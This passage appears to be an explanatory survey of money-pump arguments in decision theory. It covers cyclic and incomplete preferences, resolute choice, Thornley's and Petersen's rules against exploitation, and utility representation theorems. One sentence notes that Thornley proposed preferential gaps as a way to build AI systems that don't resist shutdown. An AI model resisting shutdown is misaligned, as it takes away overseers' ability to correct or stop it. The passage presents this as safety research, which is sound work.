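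If Carl has mushroom in the second round and accepts pineapple, he will end up with onion less a penny. If he refuses, he will be offered pineapple again and end up with that. He prefers onion less a penny, so he accepts. If he still has onion in the second round, accepting mushroom leads to pineapple and refusing leads to mushroom. He prefers pineapple, so he accepts here too. In the first round, accepting therefore leads to onion less a penny and refusing leads to pineapple, so he accepts. He makes all three swaps and loses his penny, even though he foresaw the outcome.

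A weakness of this calculation is that it assumes Carl would choose sensibly after refusing the first offer, even though it implies that refusing would be a mistake. Someone who has just made a mistake may expect to make another. If Carl expects this after some of his possible mistakes, the calculation can come out differently and he may keep his penny.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers. Carl again starts with onion, but now accepting any offer ends the trading.

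| Offer | If Carl accepts | If Carl refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He keeps onion and pays a penny | He gets offer 2 | Accepts, because refusing leads to pineapple |
| 2 | He gets pineapple | He gets offer 3 | Accepts, because refusing leads to mushroom |
| 3 | He gets mushroom | He keeps onion and pays nothing | Accepts, because he prefers mushroom to onion |

The reasoning runs from the bottom row to the top. Carl immediately pays a penny for a slice he could have kept for free by refusing three times. This is called the Upfront Money Pump.

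The argument needs only a modest assumption about Carl. As long as he has made no irrational choice, he remains rational and trusts himself to be rational at any later offer he can reach without making one. Suppose he could rationally refuse the first offer. He would then still be rational, and trust himself, at the second. If he could rationally refuse that one too, he would take mushroom at the third, and he would know this at the second. But he prefers pineapple to mushroom, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and he would take the pineapple. He would know that at the first offer, and he prefers onion less a penny to pineapple, so refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

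For a longer cycle, the seller adds an offer for each extra option. The sums can also be larger. If Carl would always pay one cent more for the next slice in the cycle, however much he was already paying, a long enough series of offers would lead him to pay more than a million dollars at the start.

Carl pays a penny to protect himself from his own later choices, and given what those choices would be, the protection is worth the price. It may therefore seem odd to call him a victim. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable for someone with Carl's preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves, because they are why Carl can't trust himself to say no three times.

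The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested that an agent with cyclic preferences should regulate itself by avoiding, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it would never pick from the full list. Onion less a penny is such a result, so Carl refuses the first offer and keeps his money. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still shows that refusing is irrational. He also constructs a money pump with chance events in which both of Carl's first moves lead to results of this kind, so self-regulation doesn't require him to refuse.

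Tom Dougherty's version doesn't need backward induction. Carl starts with one slice of each kind, and the seller offers him mushroom for onion, pineapple for mushroom, and onion for pineapple plus a penny. Carl prefers to accept each offer, whatever he does about the other two. If he accepts all three, he has the same slices and a penny less. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz report that Dougherty admits this version is much less general than the pump with repeated offers. It requires goods that come in units and tastes that don't depend on how many units Carl already has. It also requires that one swap doesn't affect his decision about the next, an assumption Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider problematic.

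### Sticking to a plan

Carl could also decide at the outset to refuse every offer, and then do so. Decision theorists call this *resolute choice*, which means acting on a plan because one has adopted it, even when one would otherwise have chosen differently. He would then keep both his onion slice and his penny. The hard part is the third refusal in the Upfront Money Pump, when the seller offers a mushroom slice that Carl prefers to the one he has.

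Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to the money pump.

| Account | What happens at the third offer | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Carl prefers mushroom but refuses it | His preferences already cover everything he cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made him prefer onion | He has escaped by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cycle was irrational |
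| Constraint | Adopting the plan has left him unable to accept | People can normally break their plans, and if Carl can't, he faces a different problem from the one in the example |
| Second-order | He prefers mushroom, but a higher-level preference for being steadfast decides the matter | That preference belongs among his overall preferences, which are the ones under discussion |
| Fine-grained | He prefers onion-and-keeping-the-plan to mushroom-and-breaking-it | The bare fact that he once adopted a plan is no reason to keep it |
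| Conservative | He keeps to the plan unless he prefers to break it | He does prefer to break it, so he accepts |

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the counter-preferential and fine-grained accounts. A defender of the counter-preferential account can say that the plan leaves Carl better off, since with it he gets the onion slice for free and without it he would have paid a penny. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies by the third offer, because Carl is then choosing between onion and mushroom, and he prefers mushroom.

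The fine-grained account again raises the question of how to tell outcomes apart. If Carl may care about whether he keeps his plans, then getting onion pizza while keeping his plan is a different outcome from getting it after dropping the plan, and the seller's scheme no longer fits his preferences. Gustafsson thinks that caring about this for its own sake is like caring about sunk costs. That is plausible when only a penny and a slice of pizza are at stake, but less obvious for someone who has made a serious resolution and would think less of themselves for dropping it.

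Rabinowicz makes a weaker claim. He grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, and argues only that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because it applies to actions one at a time. But if resoluteness is still permissible, a rational agent can have cyclic preferences without being exploited. To show that the cycle itself is irrational, Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that a rational agent with cyclic preferences can't be resolute in any of these ways.

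### Cycles with only one strict step

The coffee drinker, who dislikes sweet coffee but can't taste the difference a single grain of sugar makes, has only weak cycles in her preferences. The Upfront Money Pump fails against her because it requires a strict preference at every offer.

Gustafsson's solution is to break the ties with small payments. Suppose she moves along her row of cups from the unsweetened one until she comes to the first cup she likes less than it. Call the unsweetened cup A, the first worse cup B, and the cup just before B, C. She prefers A to B, but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Suppose she would take A at a price of 5 cents over B for nothing. Since C and A are equally good to her, she should prefer C at 2 cents to A at 5 cents. Since B and C are equally good to her, she should prefer B for nothing to C at 2 cents. Therefore

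C at 2 cents ≻ A at 5 cents ≻ B for nothing ≻ C at 2 cents.

This is a strict cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump works against it.

The argument assumes that a small payment always breaks an agent's indifference between two options. But someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar, although she would rather not pay the dollar. Gustafsson accepts that the assumption is a special case of transitivity, so relying on it partly begs the question. He replies that indifference that survives a small payment behaves like a preferential gap, and that a separate money pump works against agents with such gaps.

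His alternative argument uses gambles instead of payments. Let a die decide which cup the coffee drinker gets.

| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

If the die shows 1 or 2, the first gamble gives her A and the second gives her B, and she prefers A. In the other two columns the cups are equally good to her. The first gamble is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so it seems she should prefer it. By the same reasoning she should prefer the second gamble to the third and the third to the first, which is a strict cycle. This avoids the trouble with Austin and Boston, but the argument about cups of coffee now depends on a principle about gambles.

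Both arguments extend to every weak cycle, and neither requires the agent to have ranked every pair of options. If they work, they support Suzumura consistency, the condition that rules out weak cycles but allows some pairs to be unranked. Gustafsson also needs completeness to reach full transitivity.

A weaker assumption is enough if two of the three steps are strict. Suppose Carl becomes indifferent between mushroom and onion but keeps his other two preferences, so that onion ≻ pineapple ≻ mushroom ~ onion. He prefers pineapple to mushroom by some margin, so some small bonus, say a penny, would not be enough to make him take mushroom instead. Gustafsson assumes only that mushroom with this bonus is no worse than onion, which is very hard to deny because Carl considers the two equally good without the bonus.

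The seller now makes Carl, who has onion, up to four offers, and accepting any of them again ends the dealings. Carl can first pay a penny to keep onion, then take pineapple, then take mushroom plus a penny, and finally take mushroom alone. He might accept or refuse the last offer. He would accept the third, because mushroom plus a penny is at least as good as anything he could get by waiting and better than mushroom alone. He would accept the second, because he prefers pineapple to mushroom plus a penny. He therefore accepts the first and pays the penny, because he prefers onion less a penny to pineapple.

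It isn't clear why Carl has to accept the third offer if he is indifferent between onion and mushroom with the bonus, and is certain that he would refuse plain mushroom and keep his onion. Gustafsson maintains that waiting is still irrational because it risks a worse result with no chance of a better one. This pump also doesn't work against the coffee drinker. She is indifferent between B and C, so a bonus added to C might make her prefer it to B as well.

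### Whether the loss counts against the agent

Carl ends up with an onion slice and one penny less, and he would rather have the onion slice and the penny. But if he had kept both, he would still have preferred a mushroom slice. Whatever he ends up with, there is something he would rather have had. If that is what makes the result bad, we have judged the cycle to be a defect before the seller offers any trade, and the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

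In a 2013 article, Gustafsson welcomed the idea that the seller is unnecessary. In his version, as Levy describes it, Mr. S. chooses once from all three posts. Whichever post he chooses, he prefers another, and that is supposed to be the real defect. Levy objects that a person's preferences between pairs don't settle what they prefer when all three options are available. Offered Rome, the mountains and home together, Maurice can happily choose Rome. Adrian Piper also rejects the single-choice version and concludes that a money pump has to take place over time.

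Under the narrower principle in Gustafsson's book, an agent who knows what choices are coming is irrational to pay for what it could have kept for free. This principle doesn't mention cycles, and we can distinguish Carl's lost penny from his other disappointments without assuming that cycles are bad. One way is to use a rule that Gustafsson credits to Schwartz and discusses for another purpose. The rule excludes an option only if some other available option beats both it and everything it beats. It permits onion, because mushroom beats onion but doesn't beat pineapple, which onion beats. It permits pineapple and mushroom for similar reasons. But it excludes onion less a penny, because onion beats both that option and pineapple, the only thing that option beats. So even someone who doesn't object to cycles can agree that Carl's penny is a loss by his own standards.

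Calling Carl's preferences irrational takes a further step. Gustafsson relies on the principle that if preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. On this principle, it doesn't matter that Carl will probably never meet such a seller, and the argument doesn't aim to show that cycles are expensive in practice. In 2000, Rabinowicz questioned whether being open to exploitation necessarily proves irrationality, and he and Gustafsson leave the question open in their joint paper.

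In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that some cycles are rational. His example is Fred, who can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca, an Italian veal dish, for $6. Fred prefers the taste of the more expensive meals. He hardly cares about a $2 difference in price, but he does care about a $4 difference. He compares two meals by adding the difference in taste to how much the difference in price matters to him.

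| Change of plan | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| From spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| From saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so each change is an improvement for Fred and his preferences form a strict cycle. In the taste column, the two gains of 0.3 cancel the loss of 0.6. The cycle comes from the price column, where two steps of $2 count for 0.002 in total but one step of $4 counts for 0.799.

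Many people shop like this, ignoring small differences in price and noticing large ones. Baumann argues that Fred has no best option and so can't be at fault for failing to choose it. One might tell Fred to score each meal separately and then compare the scores, just as adding up each university's scores removed the cycle among the three universities. Baumann replies that a meal has value only in comparison with other meals, and this is the main point on which the two sides disagree. But even if he is right, Fred has reason to worry about his method, because the $4 he wants to save consists of the two sums of $2 that he didn't mind spending.

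Baumann replies to the money pump that a rational person would stop trading as soon as they saw they were being exploited. That answers the original series of swaps but not the Upfront Money Pump, which works even against someone who foresees every trade. He also points out that many people who reject cyclic preferences accept intransitive indifference, like the coffee drinker's, even though sellers can exploit it just as easily. Gustafsson avoids this inconsistency by rejecting both.

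Baumann's strongest reply is that the argument assumes Fred could have avoided his cycle. If independent reasons make the cycle acceptable, a successful money pump shows at most that Fred is inevitably and blamelessly irrational. Gustafsson could accept that Fred is blameless, since he is assessing the structure of Fred's preferences and not Fred's conduct. Whether the irrationality is inevitable depends on whether Fred could come to care about $2, which neither the seller's offers nor the proof about them settles.

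This defence does not apply to Carl if he cares only about taste. Baumann still requires preferences based on a single criterion to be transitive. His example of an irrational person is Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, purely on taste.

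## Options the agent has not ranked

The money pumps against Carl use only slices that he has ranked. They give him a reason to drop one of his preferences but no reason to form new ones. Completeness, the condition that an agent has no preferential gaps, is therefore a separate assumption.

Whether the circular-preferences argument needs completeness depends on the kind of utility function it is meant to establish. With finitely many options, the absence of strict cycles is enough for a one-way representation, no matter how many pairs of options the agent has not ranked. An exact representation requires completeness, and in that sense *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) is right to call completeness a necessary condition for representing preferences by a utility function. Anyone who wants an exact representation has to defend completeness on grounds other than the circular-preferences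 argument.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent that sometimes takes X and sometimes takes Y may be indifferent between them or may not have ranked them, and that a small bonus can separate the two cases. This challenges a simple argument for completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. According to that argument, an agent offered two options has to do something, so it prefers an option if it always takes it and is indifferent if it sometimes takes each.

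### Telling a gap from indifference

Suppose Nora can have either of two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, and she doesn't mind which. If we add an eleventh bill to one pot, she will take that one. Now suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album. Again she prefers neither, but adding a dollar to the egg may leave her still undecided.

Thornley calls a slightly improved option a *sweetening* and a slightly worsened one a *souring*. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any sweetening or souring of one creates a preference, but at least some sweetenings or sourings leave a preferential gap in place. Gaps can be wide or narrow. Adding a dollar to one option doesn't make Nora prefer it, though adding ten million dollars might.

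The test relies on transitivity. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album, so that A+ ≻ A. If Nora were indifferent between A and B, then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B would give A+ ≽ B. She couldn't also have B ≽ A+, because A ≽ B would then give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So she would strictly prefer A+ to B. By similar reasoning, indifference between A+ and B would make her strictly prefer B to A. She has neither preference, so both pairs must be gaps.

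The test can misclassify someone whose indifference is intransitive. The coffee drinker strictly prefers the unsweetened cup to the first cup she likes less than it, but she is indifferent between the cup just before that one and each of the other two. Her choices follow the same pattern as Nora's, although she has ranked every pair.

Gustafsson includes insensitivity to some sourings in his definition of a gap. He argues that the distinction between gaps and indifference would otherwise have no practical consequences. We could relabel all the indifference of an expected utility maximiser as gaps, and the agent would be no easier to exploit.

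He also points out that completeness is a weaker requirement than it seems. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. A calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without having stored it. Similarly, Carl can satisfy completeness without ever having thought about ham and olives, as long as he would reach a verdict if he did. Nora violates it if she would compare the egg with the album and still reach no verdict.

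### A ranking not yet known, or a settled attitude

A gap in a list of someone's preferences may mean only that the ranking is not yet known. Perhaps Nora hasn't thought the matter through, or perhaps we haven't asked her. Then any function that gives A+ a higher number than A is an acceptable provisional description. Leaving ties aside, there are three possibilities:

| Ranking, best first | Numbers for A+, A and B |
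|---|---|
| A+, A, B | 3, 2, 1 |
| A+, B, A | 3, 1, 2 |
| B, A+, A | 2, 1, 3 |

If Nora later discovers that she prefers the album to the egg, we cross out the first row. Until then, several utility functions fit her preferences, so we lose only uniqueness. The LessWrong post on asset pricing treats gaps in an agent's preferences this way.

If Nora's lack of a ranking is instead her settled attitude, no single utility function describes her correctly, just as none would describe Dana, the customer who hadn't ranked pineapple. The numbers 3, 2 and 1, for example, imply that Nora would always take the egg over the album, when she might take either.

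Giving unranked options equal numbers doesn't help. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell show this in *Why Not Subagents?* with an example in which they share a pizza and swap it for another only if both want to.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others. If anchovy had the same number as each of the others, pepperoni and mushroom would have the same number too, although both members prefer pepperoni.

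### Several functions instead of one

John's and David's numbers also describe Nora's preferences, with pepperoni as A+, mushroom as A and anchovy as B. Let u₁ = (3, 2, 1) and u₂ = (2, 1, 3) be the numbers for (A+, A, B), and let x ≽ y hold exactly when u₁(x) ≥ u₁(y) and u₂(x) ≥ u₂(y).

| Pair | u₁ | u₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 3 > 2 | 2 > 1 | A+ ≻ A |
| A+ and B | 3 > 1 | 2 < 3 | Preferential gap |
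| A and B | 2 > 1 | 1 < 3 | Preferential gap |

This is exactly what Nora prefers. The choice of functions matters. If we replaced u₂ with (3, 1, 2), both functions would put A+ above B, and if we instead replaced u₁ with it, both would put B above A.

Any transitive preferences among certain options have an exact description of this kind. For each option z, define a function u_z that gives x the number 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. Suppose x ≽ y. Whenever y ≽ z, transitivity gives x ≽ z, so x's number is at least as high as y's in every function. Conversely, suppose x's number is at least as high as y's in every function. Because y is at least as good as itself, u_y gives y the number 1. It therefore gives x the number 1 too, so x ≽ y.

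A set of utility functions can exactly describe an agent only if the agent's preferences are transitive. No set exactly describes an agent that prefers a to b and b to c but has not ranked a against c, because functions that all rank a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, must also all rank a at least as high as c.

Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem helps explain why several functions work. It implies that if strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycle, some complete ranking without ties keeps all of them. Suzumura's later theorem requires only consistency. When we fill the gaps one at a time, we can put either of two unranked options first. So for every gap there are two completed rankings that disagree about it, and transitive preferences are exactly the comparisons that all the completed rankings share.

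Two other results that people cite in this connection concern lotteries, unlike Szpilrajn's and Suzumura's theorems. Both keep transitivity and independence but drop completeness. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, credit Robert Aumann with starting this work in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok with proving the exact result in 2004. Aumann obtained a single function whose average is higher for one lottery than for another whenever the agent strictly prefers the first, but a higher average does not imply a preference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok obtained a set of functions such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its average is at least as high under every function in the set.

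Gustafsson reports an example of Aumann's that shows why someone might leave options unranked. You prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if the chance of coffee is high, and the gamble if it is low, but there need not be an exact chance at which you switch. Suppose two utility functions both give tea 1 and coffee 0, but one gives cocoa 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the chance of coffee is p, the gamble's expected utility is 1 − p on both functions. Both favour the gamble when the chance of coffee is below 40 per cent, and both favour cocoa when it is above 70 per cent. In between, they disagree, and you have not ranked the two options.

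Hara and colleagues also drop transitivity. They replace the set of functions with a set of groups of functions, and suggest thinking of the functions as an agent's several "selves". One lottery is at least as good as another when every group contains at least one function whose average is at least as high for the first lottery as for the second. If the preferences are also continuous and transitive, each group needs only one function, which gives the 2004 result.

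*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in its experimental data. It also claims that nobody has formulated a theory of incomplete preferences with strict cycles in the form shared by standard models of risk, with independence as an axiom. This claim seems too strong, since Hara and colleagues' theorem covers any preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence, provided each lottery is at least as good as itself.

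### Omohundro's shortcut

In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed to derive the VNM theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities rather than from axioms. Thornley argues that Omohundro ignores completeness, and so wrongly treats preferences without cycles as transitive and then wrongly treats transitive preferences as a total order, which compares every pair of options.

The agent who has a ≻ b and b ≻ c but hasn't ranked a against c is a counterexample to the first step. Nora is a counterexample to the second, since her preferences are transitive but don't rank the album against the egg. Neither mistake shows up in examples like Yudkowsky's, where the person strictly ranks every pair of toppings, so someone arguing from them could easily miss the difference.

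Omohundro's conclusion might still be true if a money pump worked against gaps in an agent's preferences as well as against cycles. An agent with gaps doesn't maximise the expected value of any single utility function. Gustafsson also relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, so those arguments lose a premise if his argument for completeness fails.

### A money pump for gaps

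Suppose Nora has the egg, A. A dealer offers her the album, B, in exchange. If she accepts, he will offer her A−, the egg back for a dollar. She prefers A to A−, but she has not ranked B against either. Neither trade goes against her preferences, yet if she makes both, she will have paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

Unlike Carl, Nora doesn't have to complete the trades. She can keep the egg, or take the album and stop. Gustafsson therefore calls the pump non-forcing and notes that it is a poor way to make money, since the dealer may end up only swapping an album for an egg.

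Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, which is never to choose an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. If Nora follows it and gives up the egg for the album, she will then refuse the egg at a price of a dollar. She does not prefer A− to B, so refusing leaves her no worse off by her own standards.

Thornley shows that the rule doesn't conflict with her preferences in a longer series of choices if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because X ≻ Y. The rule forces her to act against a preference only if Y ≻ Z. But then X ≻ Z by transitivity, so turning down X could only have led to something worse. She would have foreseen this and kept X.

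Yudkowsky replied that if Nora has no preference between two things, he will swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, and he doesn't expect her to object. That would work against an agent that accepts every such swap. But having no preference for keeping the album doesn't oblige Nora to give it up, and she can use Thornley's rule to decide when to refuse.

Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete agent that is incoherent and yet never loses out. Otherwise, he said, one could just cite a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that we can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an agent that, like Nora, prefers A to A− and has not ranked B against either. Such an agent needn't be passive, since someone who can't rank an apple against a banana may still gladly swap the apple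 for a banana and $10,000.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson objects that rules like Thornley's treat a sunk cost as a reason. When Nora chooses between the album and the egg less a dollar, she can no longer keep the egg for free. He thinks only her preferences between the remaining options should matter, and they permit either choice. He concludes that if she ends up with the egg less a dollar, her mistake was making the first trade, which exposed her to a loss without offering anything she preferred to the egg.

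This precaution protects her from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson uses the same precaution to build a pump that forces her to pay. Nora starts with the egg, and accepting any offer ends the trading. Suppose a difference of a dollar or two is never enough for her to rank the egg against the album.

| Offer | If Nora accepts | If Nora refuses | What she does, on Gustafsson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, less $1 | She gets offer 2 | Accepts, because waiting may leave her with the egg less $2 |
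| 2 | Egg, less $2 | She gets offer 3 | Either |
| 3 | Album | She gets offer 4 | Accepts, because waiting may leave her with the album less $1 |
| 4 | Album, less $1 | She keeps the egg and pays nothing | Either |

Reasoning from the bottom row up, she takes the album at the third offer, because waiting can't lead to anything she prefers to it and may lead to something worse. At the second offer, she is in effect choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might take either. So she pays $1 at the first offer to avoid the risk of paying $2, although she could have kept the egg by refusing four times.

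If Nora follows Thornley's rule, this pump fails too. If she refuses the album at the third offer, she won't take the album less $1 at the fourth. If she refuses the egg less $1 at the first offer, she won't take the egg less $2 at the second. So if she refuses the first offer, she can only end up with the egg or the album, without paying for either. Neither is worse than the egg less $1, and the egg is better, so she has no reason to pay.

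The disagreement is now about whether a rational agent may take account of what it has already turned down. Gustafsson's objection to sunk costs applies to both Nora and Carl, but his case against Carl was stronger. Carl's plan to refuse every offer failed because, once he reached the last offer, he preferred to accept it. Nora never prefers to break her plan. Her preferences leave two actions open, and she chooses between them based on what she has already turned down. It is hard to see what is irrational about that, so the money-pump argument against gaps is much weaker than the one against cycles.

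Thornley's proof does not cover agents whose strict preferences are intransitive because they have not ranked some pair of options. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, has not ranked a against c, and must choose between a and c. If it takes c, it can later pay a penny to trade up to b and another to trade up to a. An agent that foresees this takes a immediately. A critic pointed out that it would do so even if taking a at the start cost a penny, to avoid paying two later. Yet if the later trades were not on offer, it might well choose c. It is in effect paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but noted that the agent never ends up with something worse than another available option.

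### Whether following the rule amounts to completing one's preferences

If Nora always refuses A− once she has given up A for B, perhaps she has come to prefer B to A−. If preferring one thing to another just means reliably choosing it, her refusals seem to differ little from a preference. Thornley replies that a preference could require more, such as always taking the chance to make B more likely and A− less likely. A critic answers that the dealer could then replace the second choice with one between two gambles on B and A−, which would make the money pump work again.

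A better reply is that the rule depends on Nora's history. She refuses A− in favour of B only if she has turned down A. If she had never owned the egg and someone offered her B or A−, she could still take either, whereas a preference for B over A− would apply in both cases. Thornley makes the related point that even if the rule closes gaps, it does so only as the agent meets choices arranged like a money pump, not all at the start.

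Adam Bales, who defines preferences by how an agent would choose, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when used to predict the behaviour of advanced AI rather than to determine what is rational, but he doesn't develop the point. He also argues that capable systems may not avoid every possible money pump, because immunity has drawbacks and matters only if someone is likely to exploit those systems.

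Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to close them. In their example, John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will get one offer, which is anchovy with probability 1/4 and pepperoni with probability 1/2. They agree that John will stop blocking his swap, and that David will stop blocking his if a coin lands heads. The chance of moving from mushroom to anchovy is then 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and from anchovy to pepperoni it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The overall chance of anchovy stays the same, while a 1/8 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/8 chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

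The gain is real, but part of it comes from how the pair trade. They refuse every swap between unranked toppings, and they plan ahead when they sign the agreement but not when an offer arrives. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency and note that the agreement may fail if John and David expect different offers. An agent that could plan might adopt the same pattern of swaps without ranking anchovy against anything, because that pattern does better by both sets of numbers.

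Petersen takes this approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The motive comes from AI safety, where Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design systems that don't resist being shut down. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, sets aside any that it likes less than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest. It never switches to a plan that it liked less than another when both were available. Petersen proves that such an agent is never forced into a sure loss and never accepts one voluntarily, even under uncertainty. The proofs require Suzumura consistency but not transitivity.

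An agent that follows this rule for long enough might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it preferred hay, since it could equally have set off towards the water. Petersen proves that, for agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, gaps in their preferences close only if new options appear, and that even then some gaps always remain.

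A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent chooses its plan. This is fair within a single plan, since once the agent has chosen, it may act just like one with complete preferences. The difference can show up when the choice is repeated. Petersen's mule might go to the water if put back at the start, whereas a mule that preferred hay would go to the hay every time.

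## Rankings that no utility function can express

An agent can rank every pair of options, have no cycle of any kind, and still have no utility function. This can happen only when there are too many options to put in even an infinite list. With finitely many options, a utility function can always represent complete and transitive preferences exactly.

### Options that fit in a list

Suppose an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and we can list its infinitely many options as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Counting the options worse than x no longer works, because the count may be infinite, so we give the nth option a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and let u(x) be the total weight of all the options worse than x. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so u(x) always lies between 0 and 1.

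As in the finite case, this gives an exact representation. If x ≽ y, everything worse than y is also worse than x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If y ≻ x, then y's total also includes the weight of x, so u(y) > u(x).

The method works for the agent who always prefers more dollars and can have debts of any size. If we list its options as $0, $1, −$1, $2, −$2 and so on, then −$1, $0, $1 and $2 get the numbers 1/24, 1/6, 2/3 and 11/12. Listing the options differently would change the numbers but not how they rank the options.

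In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) instead numbers the options one at a time. Each new option gets a number above, below or between the earlier ones, which is always possible because there is another fraction between any two. He also shows that we only need to be able to list the levels of indifference, not the options themselves.

*Numerical representation of intransitive preferences on a countable set* (1983) proves that preferences without strict cycles have a one-way representation on a countable set, even without completeness or transitivity. One such representation gives the options positive weights with a finite sum and defines u(x) as the total weight of the options that a descending chain from x can reach. If x ≻ y, then x reaches y and everything that y reaches. Since y cannot reach itself without a cycle, u(x) > u(y). Gorno and Monteiro show that if there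 are no weak cycles either, some representation also respects indifference.

### Lexicographic preferences

Ines ranks bundles containing up to a litre of water and up to a litre of wine. She prefers the bundle with more water, however small the difference and however much wine the other has. If the amounts of water are equal, she prefers the bundle with more wine. These are *lexicographic preferences*, named after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second letter only to break ties.

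The bundle (a, b) contains a litres of water and b litres of wine. Ines's preferences are complete, since she strictly ranks any two different bundles and is indifferent between identical ones. They are also transitive, and so free of cycles. But no utility function represents them. Gorno and Monteiro prove this by the following argument, as does Dean in *Utility Maximization 2*.

1. Suppose u represents her preferences. For each amount of water a, she prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so there is an interval of numbers between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1).
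2. If a′ is more water than a, she prefers (a′, 0) to (a, 1). The interval for a′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Each interval contains a fraction. If we pick one from each, different amounts of water get different fractions.
4. We can list all the fractions, for example in order of the size of their numerators and denominators. We could therefore also list all the amounts of water.

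But no list contains every number between 0 and 1. Given any list of these numbers written as decimals, we can write a new decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. If we use only the digits 4 and 5, the new number has just one decimal form, so it cannot be on the list in another form. This contradicts step 4, so u does not exist.

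The proof uses only strict preferences, so Ines's preferences have no one-way representation either. Even a ranking without a one-way representation may therefore contain no cycle, although it must contain a cycle if the set of options is finite or countable.

The same thing can happen with a single quantity. Adapting an example of Fishburn's, suppose someone who enjoys extreme weather ranks temperatures from −10 to 10 degrees Celsius by their distance from zero, and prefers the warmer of two temperatures at the same distance. For every distance d above zero, he prefers d to −d, and the interval between their utilities would again overlap with no other such interval. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* criticises the finance textbook writers Fama and Miller for claiming that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function. The temperature ranking can be represented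 by pairs of numbers, comparing distance first and then temperature, but the note adds that some rankings cannot be represented even by infinite lists of numbers compared in this way.

Lexicographic preferences do have a utility function if the first good comes in countably many amounts. If Ines could have only whole litres of water and at most one litre of wine, then 2a + b would represent her preferences. An extra litre of water would add 2, while wine could add at most 1.

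### Debreu's condition

A set of options is *order-dense* if, whenever x ≻ y, it contains some z with x ≽ z ≽ y. Its members separate better options from worse ones. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that complete and transitive preferences have an exact representation if and only if some countable set of options is order-dense, and Ines's preferences have no such set.

The utility u(x) is a sum over the benchmarks z₁, z₂ and so on, where zₙ contributes 2⁻ⁿ if x ≽ zₙ and another 2⁻ⁿ if x ≻ zₙ. If x ≽ y, every benchmark adds at least as much to u(x) as to u(y). If x ≻ y, some benchmark z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. Either z ~ y, so x is strictly better than z but y is not, or z ≻ y, so x is at least as good as z but y is not. In both cases z adds more to u(x) than to u(y), so u(x) > u(y).

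For the converse, suppose u exists. For each interval between two fractions, choose one option whose utility lies in it, if any option's does. There are only countably many such intervals, and the chosen options separate x from y whenever a third option lies strictly between them. If nothing lies strictly between them, utility jumps from y to x. Different jumps don't overlap and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many. We can therefore add one option from the top of each jump and still have a countable set.

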